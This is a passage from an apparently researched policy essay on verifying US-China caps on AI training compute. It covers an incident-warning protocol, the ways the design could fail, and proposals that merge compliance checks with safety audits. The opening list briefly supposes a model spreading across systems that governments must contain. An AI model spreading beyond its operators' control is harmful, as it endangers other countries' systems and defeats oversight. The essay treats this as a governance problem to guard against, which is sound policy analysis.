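1. The inspector asks a colleague from another country to look at the same log entries. If both agree that the event is on the list, they tell the operator immediately.
2. They tell the host government within an hour.
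3. The host government has 24 hours to show that the operator has contained the model.
4. If it can't, the verification body sends the other government a standard form that gives the type of event, the systems at risk and the steps that would protect them. The form doesn't mention the model's size, code or abilities.
5. The run still receives a "yes" for staying under the cap. The warning alone can't justify a penalty or an inspection.

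A day is a long time if a model is spreading, but sending the warning immediately would give the host government no chance to correct a mistake. The parties might reasonably choose a shorter period for an attack already affecting other countries.

### Where the design could fail

The two governments might refuse to accept answers alone. Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on verifying compliance through their own analysis, and their draft would give both governments everything the technical body receives or generates. The design's limits on keeping and sharing data would then be almost impossible to enforce.

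The accounting may also be too imprecise to answer the questions. A site with 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a quarter, so the verifier would have to account for more than 99.8 per cent of them. Power meters are far less precise than that. Without very good sampling of detailed records, many answers would be "unresolved", and each would be a reason to ask for more access. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to enforce with this design, since the verifier could leave 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained at each site.

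If the most capable models were secret, the threshold panel would have to judge progress from published ones and might set the cap too high. Its members would soon have a good argument for opening the verification files, especially after a surprise. Both bodies would also need some of the same scarce experts, which would add to the pressure to merge them. A rule against staff moving between the two would protect secrets but make recruitment harder. Uppsala University warns that the OPCW already loses expertise because of its seven-year limit on employment.

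People might also mistake compliance for safety. An operator could advertise that international inspectors had cleared its model, when they had only confirmed that it took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train. The verification body could state in every finding that it had checked only compute, but a government under pressure to approve a product might choose not to correct the misunderstanding.

### Proposals that combine the two

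The draft by Scher and colleagues makes one technical body responsible for tracking chips, monitoring training and revising the thresholds. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator must provide all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The technical body can request checkpoints, including the finished model, and can pause a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

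The draft protects operators against theft. Staff have only supervised access to the data, and inspectors may not take storage devices away. But these protections do little to stop inspectors from judging safety, which is part of their job.

Combining the functions allows a much faster response under the treaty. If monitoring revealed a method that made training seven times as efficient, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold at once. The change would last 30 days and then need approval from both the United States and China. If the functions were separate, the threshold panel might not hear about the method until somebody published it.

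*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also combines the functions, but uses compute mainly to decide which developers need oversight. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine developers' models, information security and governance practices. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The compute total would only trigger a safety assessment, much as it does in EU law.

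Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Including deployment makes it harder to fully separate judging compliance from judging safety. An auditor could check that a company had deployed only approved models by comparing a list of its deployed models with a list of approved ones, but somebody would have to decide which models to approve.

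AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes the broadest access. Inspectors could work alongside laboratory staff, question them, and direct AI agents to search company data for possible violations. This needs little new technology and would make a training run very hard to hide, but the inspectors could hardly avoid learning about safety. The article predicts that China would have strong incentives to agree if the United States slowed its development and offered reciprocal audits. That would answer the claim that rivals will accept only narrow checks, but neither government has yet offered the other anything like these audits.

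The choice depends largely on how likely a government thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan could leak sensitive information, but accept this because they think continuing the race could kill everyone. A government that considers this unlikely probably won't let a rival's inspectors read its laboratories' code before every training run. Scher and colleagues don't expect states to accept their full agreement immediately, and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. A chip cap, or a training cap high enough to check with rough accounting, could be an early step that doesn't require governments to agree on which models are safe.
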